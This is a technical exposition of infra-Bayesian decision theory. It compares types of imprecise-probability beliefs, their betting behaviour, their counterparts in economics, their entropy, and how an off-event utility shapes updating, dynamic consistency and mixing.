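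Kosoy claimed a formal grade only for these three types, and the coin-and-urn belief min(10/9·f(0), 5/9·f(1) + 4/9) illustrates why. Its guarantee is 0.9v if outcome 0 is certain and 1.8v − 0.8 if outcome 1 is certain. The first guarantee is stronger at v = 0.5 (0.45 against 0.1), but the second is stronger at v = 0.9 (0.82 against 0.81), so a single grade per distribution can't describe the belief.

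The reply gives a set of a-measures a meaning but only partly answers the objection. No draw from an urn could settle whether certainty of outcome 0 should have grade 1/3 or 1/4. The grade expresses how much of the guarantee an agent insists on keeping if that distribution is the true one, which depends partly on what the agent wants. When λ and b come from updating an earlier belief on an observation, however, the facts do determine them.

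### Betting part of one's wealth

The reader also asked whether worst-case valuation represents uncertainty or merely risk aversion. In the reader's example, a fair coin produces the even bits of a sequence and another agent chooses the odd ones, perhaps with a slight preference for 1. A risk-averse gambler might place a small bet on 1 at an odd position, but someone with full Knightian uncertainty about the other agent would never bet on the odd bits. A reply in the thread pointed out that a learner holds several hypotheses, some of which treat the odd bits as partly predictable, so it would bet on them occasionally and stop if it kept losing.

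Kosoy answered the point about small bets with an example. An agent has half a dollar and can stake any part of it on either outcome at even odds. Its belief is h(f) = min(3f(0), f(1)) and its utility is linear in money. If it stakes s on outcome 1, it ends with ½ − s on outcome 0 and ½ + s on outcome 1, and the value is

min(3(½ − s), ½ + s).

The first term falls as s grows and the second rises, and they meet at s = ¼, where both equal ¾. The agent therefore bets half its money, since staking nothing is worth ½ and staking everything is worth 0. The bet leaves it with ¼ or ¾, so its expected wealth is ¼ + p/2. This equals ¾ times the grade (1 + 2p)/3, so the guarantee is exact under every distribution.

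An agent with a crisp belief never has a reason to do this. Let w be its wealth and r(x) its net gain per dollar staked if the outcome is x. By the crisp equation h(c + af) = c + a·h(f), a stake of s is worth

h(w + s·r) = w + s·h(r).

This is linear in s, so the agent stakes as much as it can if h(r) is positive and nothing if h(r) is negative. If h(r) is zero, every stake is equally good. With p anywhere in [0.2, 0.6], an even-odds bet has h(r) = 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on outcome 1 and h(r) = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on outcome 0, so the agent declines both. If a bet on outcome 1 pays a profit of 5 for every dollar staked, h(r) = 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the agent stakes everything it has.

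This argument holds only for linear utility and a single bet. With two bets on offer, a crisp agent may divide its money to hedge. Suppose it is completely ignorant about which of two outcomes will occur, and each outcome has a ticket that returns three times the stake. With half a dollar, it can put ¼ on each ticket and be certain of ¾, whereas putting everything on one ticket has a worst case of 0.

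The intermediate types also differ in how the best stake changes with wealth. In the table, all bets are at even odds, and the homogeneous agent bets on outcome 1 while the other two bet on outcome 0.

| Belief | Best stake at wealth w | Stake at w = 0.5 | Stake at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous: min(3f(0), f(1)) | w/2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Cohomogeneous: min(f(0), ½f(1) + ½) | (1 − w)/3 | 0.167 | 0.067 |
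| C-additive: min(f(0), f(1) + 0.3) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The homogeneous agent stakes a fixed share of its wealth, because rescaling all payoffs doesn't change how it ranks them. The C-additive agent stakes a fixed amount, because adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change its ranking. The cohomogeneous agent stakes a fixed share of the distance between its wealth and the best payoff, 1, so it stakes less as its wealth approaches 1.

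### What mass and a guaranteed payoff can mean

Homogeneous beliefs suit a person who objects only to guaranteed payoffs. Kosoy and Appel suggest C-additive beliefs for someone who accepts guaranteed payoffs but, in Appel's phrase, is "a real stickler for everything being a probability distribution". A person who rejects guaranteed payoffs and also insists on probability distributions can use only crisp beliefs.

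In a cohomogeneous belief, λ and b can be read as the probabilities of the draw and of Nirvana. In a C-additive belief, μ already has the full probability of 1, so b can't be a probability. One can instead imagine an adversary who chooses the distribution, with b added to the agent's expected utility when the adversary chooses μ. Implausible distributions have a larger b, so the adversary chooses them only when they would hurt the agent enough to outweigh it.

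Appel asked how to interpret a mass above 1 but offered no answer. The grades suggest that it reduces the influence of μ. A mass of 3, for example, triples the expected payoff under μ, so μ determines the worst case only when that payoff is very low. This interpretation fails when payoffs are negative, because tripling a loss makes it worse, and the distributions with the lowest grades become the most influential. That is why h(f) = min(3f(0), f(1)) values a certain loss of 1 at −3. For cohomogeneous beliefs, the interpretation fails for payoffs above 1, where a low λ no longer makes a distribution less influential. The C-additive interpretation works for payoffs of any size.

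### The same beliefs in economics

Economists reached most of these types earlier by studying an agent's preferences between "acts". An act becomes a payoff function in this theory once a utility function turns its consequences into numbers. Economists ask which consistency rules imply that the preferences have a given form.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; published 1989) is the source for crisp beliefs. It begins with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People tend to be indifferent between the colours within each urn but to prefer any bet on urn A to any bet on urn B, and no single probability distribution gives these preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a closed convex set of distributions.

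Under their main axiom, certainty-independence, an agent that prefers f to g still prefers f after mixing both in the same proportion with the same constant act. From the axioms they derive a monotone functional h that satisfies h(c + af) = c + a·h(f), which means that it scales with the payoff and constants can be pulled out. With finitely many outcomes, this is exactly the crisp functional. With infinitely many, they also admit finitely additive probabilities, which can give every natural number probability 0 and still add up to 1. Complete ignorance about a natural number is therefore a legitimate belief in their theory, although it isn't an infradistribution.

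The C-additive type corresponds to the variational preferences of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*. Their agent ranks acts by the minimum over all distributions p of

E[u(f), p] + c(p),

which is the expected utility of f under p plus a term c(p) that doesn't depend on f. Setting b = c(p) turns this into a set of a-measures with λ = 1. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is the special case in which c is 0 on the credal set and infinite elsewhere. Another special case is the multiplier preferences that Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced into macroeconomics, for which Strzalecki, in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, gives axioms. There c(p) is a constant θ times the relative entropy of p with respect to a reference distribution q, a measure of how far p departs from q.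 If q is a fair coin and θ = 1, a bet that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails is worth about 0.38. The worst case is a coin that lands heads 27% of the time, for which the expected payoff is 0.27 and the relative entropy is 0.11.

For finitely many outcomes this is a C-additive infradistribution, but it can fail to be one when there are infinitely many. Suppose q gives every natural number a positive probability. Then a distribution that puts all its probability on one number has finite relative entropy to q, however large the number is. So for every compact set, H contains a measure that lies entirely outside it, which violates the fourth condition in the definition.

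The closest relative of the fuzzy-set reading is Chateauneuf and Faro (2008), in *Ambiguity through Confidence Functions*, which appeared in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* in 2009. They attach to each distribution p a degree of confidence φ(p) between 0 and 1, and explicitly call φ a fuzzy set of priors. Their agent ranks acts by the minimum of

(1/φ(p)) · E[u(f), p]

over the distributions whose confidence is at least some threshold α₀. This is a homogeneous belief with λ = 1/φ(p). For Ellsberg's urn B, they suggest φ(p) = 4(p − p²), where p is the chance of red, so that confidence is 1 at an even split and falls to 0 at the extremes. With a threshold of 0.64, for example, p can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. A bet that pays 1 on red is then worth 0.31. A crisp belief on the same interval gives 0.2, because it takes the extreme of 0.2 as seriously as the even split.

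Chateauneuf and Faro weaken certainty-independence to allow a taste for smoothing. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a sure 2 and an act that pays 1 in one state and 4 in the other. Mixing the act evenly with the sure 2 gives payoffs of 1.5 and 3. Certainty-independence requires the mixture to be worth exactly 2, but the agent might prefer it because its payoffs are more even than the act's. The homogeneous belief h(f) = min(2f(0), f(1)) produces this preference, since it values the act at min(2, 4) = 2 and the mixture at min(3, 3) = 3. Chateauneuf and Faro keep independence only for mixtures with the worst consequence, whose utility they set to 0, and add an axiom that limits the taste for smoothing to a factor δ = 1/α₀. For a-measures, δ is an upper bound on λ. When δ = 1, their model reduces to Gilboa and Schmeidler's, just as a belief that is both homogeneous and 1-Lipschitz is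 crisp.

Their theory covers only nonnegative utilities, the range in which the grade 1/λ makes sense. Of the confidence functions that represent the same preferences, they single out the largest. This function assigns each distribution the lowest ratio, over all acts, of the act's expected utility to the utility of an equally good constant act. For h(f) = min(3f(0), f(1)), this gives (1 + 2p)/3, the same grade as before.

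Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Maxmin weighted expected utility*, argue that Chateauneuf and Faro's representation is only one of many possible. Replacing 1/φ with 1/φ² would leave the class of preferences unchanged, since one can relabel the degrees of confidence to compensate. The number attached to a distribution therefore has meaning only through the factor that multiplies the utility. They also treat utilities that are never positive, where a larger factor gives a distribution more influence and φ itself can be the factor. This version matches the cohomogeneous type, because when the utility is f − 1, the rule's value is the minimum of λ(μ(f) − 1), which is h(f) − 1.

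*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) uses weights of this kind to compare regrets instead of utilities. Kosoy's reservation is that minimising the worst regret combines poorly with learning. The closest learning counterpart to minimising the worst regret is the adversarial bandit, a slot-machine problem in which an opponent sets the rewards, and the corresponding guarantees are statistically infeasible for environments with changing states.

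A grade inferred from observed preferences depends on which payoffs the agent can face. The beliefs h(f) = f(0) and h(f) = min(f(0), f(1) + 1) agree on all payoffs between 0 and 1, but the second includes certainty of outcome 1, with b = 1, and the first does not include it. In *The structure of variational preferences*, Cerreia Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2015) show that a smallest and a largest function c characterise all the functions that represent the same variational preferences. They interpret the smallest as the agent's attitude toward uncertainty and the largest as the uncertainty the agent perceives. The reader's objection was about the same distinction between what belongs to the agent and what belongs to the world.

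### Entropy

The types also differ in whether entropy describes them. The Shannon entropy S(μ) of a probability distribution μ is the average length of the message needed to report an outcome, using the code best suited to μ. A code designed for a distribution q reports the outcome x with a message of length −ln q(x), in units called nats. For an infradistribution on finitely many outcomes, Kosoy and Appel choose the code whose worst-case expected length is lowest, and obtain

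entropy of h = the highest value of λ·S(μ) over the minimal points with λ + b = 1.

The entropy of a crisp belief is the highest entropy in its credal set. If p can be anywhere in [0.1, 0.3], that is the entropy of p = 0.3, about 0.61 nats. For a cohomogeneous belief, each entropy is first multiplied by λ, the chance that there is an outcome to report, since nothing needs reporting in Nirvana. The belief min(f(0), ½f(1) + ½) has entropy 0.48, reached at p = 0.38 and λ = 0.72. A fair coin has more entropy, but λ is only ⅔ there, which gives ⅔ × 0.69 ≈ 0.46.

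The restriction to λ + b = 1 comes from the definition, which measures how h changes when the payoff moves slightly from the constant 1. For the payoff 1 + εg, a minimal point gives the value λ + b + ελμ(g). Once ε is small enough, a point with λ + b above 1 no longer gives the lowest value.

Entropy can therefore fail to reflect most of a homogeneous or C-additive belief. In min(3f(0), f(1)), the only minimal point with λ + b = 1 is certainty of outcome 1, and in min(f(0), f(1) + 0.3), it is certainty of outcome 0, so both beliefs have zero entropy, like complete certainty. Yet the C-additive one assigns a value of 0.5 to a payoff of 0.8 on outcome 0 and 0.2 on outcome 1, while an agent certain of outcome 0 would value it at 0.8. Appel thinks that applying entropy to infradistributions in general stretches the definition beyond its purpose, and expects it to matter only for cohomogeneous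 beliefs, which include crisp beliefs.

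## What happens to each type when the belief is updated?

Suppose a light comes on with probability 0.9 in world 1 and 0.1 in world 2, and an agent has no idea which world it is in. Its belief is the credal set containing both worlds' distributions and all their mixtures. If the light comes on, the agent will choose between several options. For each option, let E1 and E2 be the expected payoffs in worlds 1 and 2, given that the light is on.

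### Why conditioning each distribution separately fails

The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it, which economists call full Bayesian updating. Once the light is on, the agent's belief consists of all mixtures of the two conditional distributions, and an option is worth min(E1, E2). The probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 no longer matter.

The agent receives 0 if the light stays off. If it comes on, the agent can take either a sure 0.5 or an act with E1 = 0.3 and E2 = 1. The table compares the values before the light comes on with those after separate conditioning.

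| Option | In advance, world 1 | In advance, world 2 | Worst case in advance | Worst case after separate conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| Sure 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

An agent that plans in advance decides to take the act if the light comes on. When the light does come on, it takes the sure 0.5 instead, although its plan already accounted for everything it has learned. Beforehand, it would accept a certain loss of up to 0.05 to bind itself to the plan.

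The agent's choices violate dynamic consistency. This requires that if an agent prefers option A to option B before an observation, and the two have the same payoff whenever the observation doesn't occur, then it still prefers A after making the observation. An agent with a single probability distribution always meets this requirement, because its expected payoff is the sum of a part from cases where the observation occurs and a part from cases where it doesn't, and the second part is the same for both options. A worst case doesn't split up this way, because the payoff when the observation doesn't occur helps determine which world is worst.

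With a payoff of 0 when the light is off, world 2 is worse for both options because the light rarely comes on there. If the agent receives 1 when the light is off, world 1 is worse for both. The act is then worth 0.27 + 0.1 = 0.37 in advance and the sure 0.5 is worth 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so the best plan is to take the sure 0.5. The two options are equally good in advance when the payoff with the light off is 0.275, with the act better below that and the sure 0.5 better above it.

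Many economists also accept consequentialism, the principle that an agent's preferences after an observation should depend only on payoffs that are still possible. The agent with the light can't satisfy both principles, because its plan depends on what it would have received if the light had stayed off. An update that doesn't depend on this payoff must contradict the plan in one case or the other.

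### The update rule

Kosoy and Appel's rule makes the missing payoff an explicit input, the off-event utility g. The other input is a likelihood function L, where L(x) is the probability that outcome x produces the observation. The updated belief assigns a payoff f the value

(h|L,g)(f) = [h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)] / [h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)].

At each outcome, the agent expects a payoff of Lf + (1 − L)g, since it gets f if the observation occurs and g if it doesn't. The rest of the formula is the normalisation used earlier for the coin-and-urn game.

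In the light example, the outcomes can be the two worlds. The belief is the sharp belief h(f) = min(f(1), f(2)), where f(1) and f(2) are E1 and E2 respectively. The likelihood L is 0.9 in world 1 and 0.1 in world 2. With infinitely many outcomes, L has to be continuous, because an infradistribution assigns values only to continuous payoffs. A function that jumps from 1 inside an event to 0 outside it usually isn't continuous, which is one reason Kosoy and Appel state the rule for graded likelihoods.

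Normalisation preserves the ranking of payoffs, so the updated belief ranks options exactly as h ranked them in advance with g as the payoff outside the event. This makes the agent dynamically consistent, meaning that it sticks to its plan, provided g is what it would really have received outside the event. With any other g, the agent behaves as though it had planned for a different situation.

If h is an ordinary probability distribution μ, the choice of g doesn't affect the update. The term μ((1 − L)g) cancels within both the numerator and the denominator, leaving μ(Lf)/μ(L), which is Bayes' rule.

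Let P be the denominator of the rule. The update turns each a-measure (λμ, b) into one whose measure is λμ multiplied by L and divided by P, and whose guaranteed payoff is

[b + λμ((1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)] / P.

To update, the agent removes the part of each measure that the observation excludes, adds the payoff from that part to the guaranteed payoff b, and then normalises. In the light example, before normalisation, world 1 becomes an a-measure with mass 0.9 and guaranteed payoff 0.1g, and world 2 becomes one with mass 0.1 and guaranteed payoff 0.9g.

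P takes the place of the probability of the observation in Bayes' rule. When g = 0, P is h(L), the lowest probability that the credal set gives to the observation, which is 0.1 for the light. When g = 1, P is 1 − h(1 − L), the highest probability, 0.9. For g between 0 and 1, P measures how much the agent's worst case depends on what happens inside the event. If P is 0, nothing the agent does inside the event affects its worst case, and the update is undefined.

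An agent with a prior over several hypotheses multiplies each hypothesis's weight by that hypothesis's P, then normalizes the weights. Suppose it gives weight ½ to the two-world belief and ½ to a hypothesis under which the light certainly has probability 0.5. After the light comes on, the weight of the two-world belief is 1/6 if g = 0, ½ if g = ½ and about 0.64 if g = 1. A hypothesis with P = 0 gets no weight, so the agent then acts on the hypotheses under which its choices matter.

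Updating on L and then on L′ gives the same belief as a single update on the product LL′, as long as g stays the same.

### Three values of the off-event utility

The next table applies the rule to the light with three constant values of g.

| g | Worst case in advance | The same with E1 = E2 = 0 | The same with E1 = E2 = 1 | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | min(0.9E1, 0.1E2) | 0 | 0.1 | min(9E1, E2) |
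| ½ | min(0.9E1 + 0.05, 0.1E2 + 0.45) | 0.05 | 0.55 | min(1.8E1, 0.2E2 + 0.8) |
| 1 | min(0.9E1 + 0.1, 0.1E2 + 0.9) | 0.1 | 1 | min(E1, E2/9 + 8/9) |

The pairs (λ, b) below give the mass and guaranteed payoff for worlds 1 and 2, in that order. With g = 0, the pairs are (9, 0) and (1, 0). Both have b = 0, so the updated belief is homogeneous. With g = 1, they are (1, 0) and (1/9, 8/9). Both satisfy λ + b = 1, so the belief is cohomogeneous. With g = ½, they are (1.8, 0) and (0.2, 0.8). This belief has no minimal point at (1, 0), so it belongs to none of the named types, like the belief in the coin-and-urn game.

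Applied to the two options, these beliefs reproduce the plans.

| g | Value of the act | Value of the sure 0.5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | the act |
| ½ | 0.54 | 0.9 | the sure 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | the sure 0.5 |

A sure 0.5 can be worth 0.9 after the update because normalisation changes the scale, as it did in the coin-and-urn game. With g = ½, the plan to take the sure 0.5 is worth 0.5 in advance. Normalisation then rescales the range from 0.05 to 0.55 so that it runs from 0 to 1, which turns 0.5 into 0.9.

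### Which types survive an update

Updating a homogeneous belief with g = 0 gives a homogeneous belief. When g = 0, the update formula changes the guaranteed payoff b of an a-measure to b/P, because the formula's other two terms are zero. So if all of a belief's minimal points have b = 0, the same is true after the update.

With g = 1, the new mass is λμ(L)/P and the new guaranteed payoff is [b + λμ(1 − L) − h(1 − L)]/P. Since μ(L) and μ(1 − L) add up to 1, the sum of the two is

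[λ + b − h(1 − L)] / P.

When a cohomogeneous belief is updated with g = 1, P equals 1 − h(1 − L), so a point with λ + b = 1 becomes another point with λ + b = 1. The updated belief is therefore also cohomogeneous.

The update doesn't preserve any other named type in general, for either value of g. The light example shows this for most of them. The initial belief about the two worlds is sharp, so it also belongs to every other named type. After the update, the masses of world 1 and world 2 are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1 whatever g is, because both are divided by the same P. Crisp and C-additive beliefs need both masses to equal 1, so the updated belief is neither.

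The 1-Lipschitz type needs a separate example for g = 1, since the light gives a cohomogeneous belief there and all cohomogeneous beliefs are 1-Lipschitz. Take the C-additive belief h(f) = min(f(0), f(1) + 0.3) and an observation that rules out outcome 0. With g = 1, the rule gives

[min(1, f(1) + 0.3) − 0.3] / 0.7 = min(1, f(1)/0.7).

After the update, a payoff of 0.7 on the only remaining outcome has value 1. One minimal point has mass 1/0.7, about 1.43, so the updated belief is neither C-additive nor 1-Lipschitz.

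| Type before the update | After an update with g = 0 | After an update with g = 1 | After an update with g = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distribution | ordinary distribution | ordinary distribution | ordinary distribution |
| Sharp, affine or crisp | homogeneous | cohomogeneous | possibly no named type |
| Homogeneous | homogeneous | possibly no named type | possibly no named type |
| Cohomogeneous | possibly no named type | cohomogeneous | possibly no named type |
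| C-additive or 1-Lipschitz | possibly no named type | possibly no named type | possibly no named type |

A crisp belief stays crisp when g is constant and all its distributions give the observation the same probability. If the light had probability 0.5 in both worlds, the updated belief would be min(E1, E2) for every constant g, as with separate conditioning. λ and b therefore reflect differences in the probability that distributions in the credal set give the observation.

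### Ignoring the cases that an observation rules out

In a follow-up to Kosoy and Appel's first post, Appel argues for setting g = 1 when an agent doesn't know or care what would have happened if the light had stayed off. Setting g = 0 seems the natural way to leave those cases out, and the first post described it as the choice that corresponds to standard updating.

Updating with g = 0 means assuming that the agent does as badly as possible when the observation doesn't occur. The worst case is then usually a distribution under which the observation was unlikely, and the agent concentrates on improving its payoff there. In min(9E1, E2), world 2 determines the value unless E1 is less than a ninth of E2, even though the light was nine times less likely in world 2. Updating with g = 1 means assuming that the agent does as well as possible when the observation doesn't occur. In min(E1, E2/9 +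 8/9), world 1 determines the value unless E1 exceeds 8/9 and E2 is lower than E1. Appel calls this "clearly more sensible behavior".

The contrast grows as the light becomes less likely in world 2. If its probability there is 0.0001, the update with g = 0 gives min(9000E1, E2), so for payoffs between 0 and 1, world 2 determines nearly every choice even though the light almost rules it out. If the light is impossible in world 2, the update with g = 0 is undefined because P = 0, while the update with g = 1 gives min(E1, 1). This equals E1 for any payoff up to 1, so world 2 has no effect, as in a Bayesian update.

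The earlier urn with red, black and yellow balls leads to the same conclusion. The observer knows only that exactly a third of the balls are red, and then learns that the ball drawn isn't yellow. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the update with g = 0 gives f(red), so the observer becomes certain of red. The update with g = 1 gives ⅓·f(red) + ⅔·f(black), the expected payoff for an urn without yellow balls. Neither result follows from the evidence alone, since the share of red among the non-yellow balls could be anything from a third to 1. The update with g = 0 corresponds to the composition that made the observation least likely, and the update with g = 1 to the one that made it most likely.

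Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had reached an equivalent rule in 1993, formulated for preferences, without a-measures or functionals. Their agent fixes one act to fill in the payoffs outside the observed event. After the observation, it prefers one option to another if it preferred the first in advance when both had those payoffs filled in. Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, explains that they favoured filling in the best prize, which corresponds to g = 1, because they regarded it as the pessimistic choice, suited to an agent that dislikes uncertainty. The agent reasons that it would have received the best prize if the event had not happened, so the news is a disappointment. Appel also recommends g = 1, because it gives more influence to distributions that predicted the observation well.

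According to Pires, filling in the best prize corresponds to maximum-likelihood updating, in which the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the event the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. The three-colour urn illustrates this. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved the match for agents that can be described both by credal sets and by probabilities that don't have to add up. The two-world belief falls outside this overlap, and the match there is only approximate. Maximum likelihood would keep only world 1 and value every option at E1. If a dark light pays 1, an option with E1 = 0.95 and E2 = 0 is worth min(0.955, 0.9) = 0.9 in advance, while a sure 0.9 is worth min(0.91, 0.99) = 0.91. The agent therefore plans to take the sure 0.9. The update with g = 1 preserves this plan, but an agent that had discarded world 2 would switch to the other option.

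Wang (2003), in *Conditional preferences and updating*, reports a result by Gilboa and Schmeidler for Choquet expected utility, a theory in which probabilities don't have to add up. The updated preferences fit the same theory only if the filled-in payoff is the highest or lowest possible. Likewise, g = 1 and g = 0 are the values that preserve a type among infradistributions.

Appel's argument concerns agents that want to ignore the cases an observation rules out. An agent that cares about those cases should set g to the payoff it would have received in them. If that payoff is 0 with the light off, updating with g = 1 makes the agent take the sure 0.5 and abandon its plan, just as separate conditioning does.

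### Rules that keep a credal set

Economists have also looked for rules that update a credal set to another credal set. Kovach (2021) observes that worst-case expected utility has no obvious counterpart to Bayes' rule and proposes a rule that covers both full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating.

Pires defends full Bayesian updating, which conditions each distribution separately, with an axiom that connects choices before and after an observation. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an option and a sure payoff y after observing an event. Then before the observation, it should be indifferent between y for certain and a package that gives it the option if the event occurs and y if it doesn't. If every distribution gives the event positive probability, an agent that follows this axiom and the usual axioms for worst-case preferences must use full Bayesian updating.

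The act in the example satisfies the axiom. Its value after separate conditioning is 0.3. A package that gives the act if the light is on and 0.3 if it is off has an expected payoff of 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.30 in world 1 and 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37 in world 2, so its worst case is also 0.30. For the sure 0.5, the matching package gives 0.5 if the light is off. The reversal occurs because separate conditioning uses each option's own value as the payoff when the light is off, whereas a plan has a single payoff for that case.

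Pires concedes that the rule may seem extreme, because the agent keeps distributions that gave a very small probability to what happened, but considers it the most appropriate rule. An agent cautious enough to use the worst case wouldn't reject a distribution unless it were sure the distribution was false.

Separate conditioning can also be harmless. Suppose the agent thinks that the probability of the light has no connection with what follows. Its credal set then includes a light with probability 0.9 followed by world 2's conditional distribution, and a light with probability 0.1 followed by world 1's. Writing m for min(E1, E2), the worst case in advance is

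min(0.9m + 0.1g, 0.1m + 0.9g),

which rises with m for every g. Separate conditioning ranks options by m, so it agrees with the plan whatever the agent would have received in the dark. The act is now worth only 0.03 in advance when g = 0, against 0.05 for the sure 0.5. The original example goes wrong because seeing the light carries information about the payoffs, and separate conditioning discards it.

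That escape works for one particular observation but not for all possible ones. Wang cites a theorem by Epstein and LeBreton about the axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage used to justify maximising expected utility. One of them, the sure-thing principle, requires that when two options have the same outcomes outside an event, the preference between them doesn't depend on what those outcomes are. Epstein and LeBreton showed that an agent that gives up only this axiom and remains dynamically consistent must still update as a Bayesian.

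In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff avoid the difficulty by letting the update depend on the choice problem. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to a subset of its credal set that depends on its preferences, the event, the available options and the option it had planned to choose. If a dark light pays 0, for example, the agent can keep to its plan by dropping world 1, since the act pays 1 in world 2. If a dark light pays 1, the agent can do so by dropping world 2. Hanany and Klibanoff describe their rules as the first to reconcile the usual choices in Ellsberg's experiment with dynamic consistency for every event the agent considers possible. The updated belief is still a credal set, but a different choice problem can require a different subset. Kosoy and Appel's update also depends on the off-event payoff, but once that payoff is fixed, a single updated belief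 covers every option the agent might face.

### General beliefs as updates of crisp ones

Updating a crisp belief can produce a belief of no named type. Conversely, if λ + b is bounded above across the minimal points of an infradistribution h, then h is an update of a crisp belief defined on a slightly larger set of outcomes.

To construct the crisp belief, add two outcomes to the original ones, a bad outcome with off-event payoff 0 and a good outcome with off-event payoff 1. Then turn each minimal point (λμ, b) into a probability distribution with

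- probability λ/N on the original outcomes, distributed according to μ;
- probability b/N on the good outcome;
- probability 1 − (λ + b)/N on the bad outcome.

The three probabilities add up to 1, and the condition λ + b ≤ N ensures that none of them is negative. The credal set consists of these distributions, their mixtures and the limits of those mixtures. Now let the agent observe that neither of the added outcomes occurred. For a payoff f on the original outcomes, each distribution has the expected payoff

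(λ/N)·μ(f) + (b/N)·1 + 0 = [λμ(f) + b]/N.

The worst case over the credal set is therefore h(f)/N. It equals 0 when f = 0 and 1/N when f = 1, so the normalisation multiplies it by N and gives back h(f).

For the coin-and-urn belief min(10/9·f(0), 5/9·f(1) + 4/9), the construction uses N = 10/9 and two distributions. The first is certain of outcome 0. The second gives probability 0.5 to outcome 1, 0.4 to the good outcome and 0.1 to the bad one. Their worst case is min(f(0), 0.5f(1) + 0.4), which equals 0.9 when f = 1. Dividing by 0.9 gives the original belief.

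A homogeneous belief has b = 0 at every minimal point, so the construction never uses the good outcome, and the belief is the g = 0 update of a crisp one. In a cohomogeneous belief, λ + b = 1, so N can be 1, the bad outcome always has probability 0, and the belief is the g = 1 update of a crisp one. Combined with the preservation results, this shows that homogeneous beliefs are exactly the g = 0 updates of crisp beliefs, and cohomogeneous beliefs are exactly the g = 1 updates.

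This also suggests an answer to Appel's question of what a mass above 1 could mean. Suppose one distribution made the observation certain and led to outcome 0, while another gave the observation probability 1/3 and led to outcome 1. Updating then gives the homogeneous belief min(3f(0), f(1)). The mass 3 is the ratio between the two probabilities, and it exceeds 1 only because the normalisation divides by the lower one.

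The condition λ + b ≤ N excludes some infradistributions. Consider a C-additive belief on outcomes 0 and 1 in which the distribution that gives outcome 0 probability p has the guaranteed payoff b = 1/p − 1. As p approaches 0, b grows without limit, so no N is large enough. But if all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the worst case is never above 1, so points with b above 1 never determine it. Dropping them doesn't change the value of any payoff in this range, and N can then be the largest λ plus 1. For an agent whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every infradistribution is therefore equivalent to an update of a crisp belief.

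### Whether the theory needed an update rule

In an online discussion of infra-Bayesianism, a participant said that researchers working with sets of probability distributions had not found a good update rule, and that infradistributions solved this problem. The participant added that guarantees in worlds no computer could simulate, where a learner can describe only some of the regularities, require beliefs general enough to have such a rule. Kosoy replied that Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper already contained the correct rule, and that the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism was combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. Kosoy also doubted that the guarantees required the update rule, and wrote that in practice "it seems more important to have nice learning algorithms".

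The light example partly supports this doubt. An agent with a credal set can choose a complete plan in advance, with one instruction in case the light comes on and another in case it stays off, and then follow it. It never needs to update, so its belief stays crisp. The update rule only reproduces this agent's choices.

The rule also saves less work than Bayes' rule. A Bayesian can ignore the branch in which the light stayed off, while an agent that uses g needs to know what it would have received there. If it would also have faced a choice in the dark, g depends on that choice, so the agent must already have worked out that part of its plan. The rule helps most when g is easy to obtain, for example when the other branch ends in a fixed payoff or when the agent sets g = 1 to ignore it. The agent can then discard the outcomes that its observations have excluded and solve a smaller problem.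 However, its belief does not stay crisp, even if it was crisp before the update.

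## Which types survive mixing, composition and combination?

Updating preserves a type only in special cases. Kosoy and Appel also define operations that build new beliefs from old ones without any observation, and these preserve far more types. All of them preserve the homogeneous, cohomogeneous, C-additive, 1-Lipschitz and crisp types, but only some preserve the sharp and affine types, which are special kinds of crisp belief.

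### Mixing with known weights

Suppose a fair coin decides which of two urns an agent draws from. In urn A, the probability of outcome 1 can be anywhere in [0.2, 0.6], and in urn B it is 0.9. The agent's belief about the draw is a mixture. With weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1, a mixture has the functional

h(f) = w₁h₁(f) + w₂h₂(f) + …

A payoff of 0.8 on outcome 0 and 0.2 on outcome 1 is worth 0.44 for urn A and 0.26 for urn B, so it is worth their average, 0.35, for the mixture. The mixture is again a credal set, in which the probability of outcome 1 ranges from 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. The payoff's expected value is lowest at 0.75, where it is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35, as before.

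In the set description, each member of the mixture is a weighted sum of one a-measure from each belief, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. On the plane from the second section, every dot of the mixture therefore lies between dots of the original beliefs. The five types correspond to the horizontal axis, the sloping line, the vertical line, the strip and the corner. Each region contains every point between any two of its points, so mixing beliefs of one type gives a belief of the same type.

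Mixing two different types can produce a belief of no named type. An even mixture of the homogeneous belief min(3f(0), f(1)) and the cohomogeneous belief min(f(0), ½f(1) + ½) has a minimal point with λ = 1.75 and b = 0.25.

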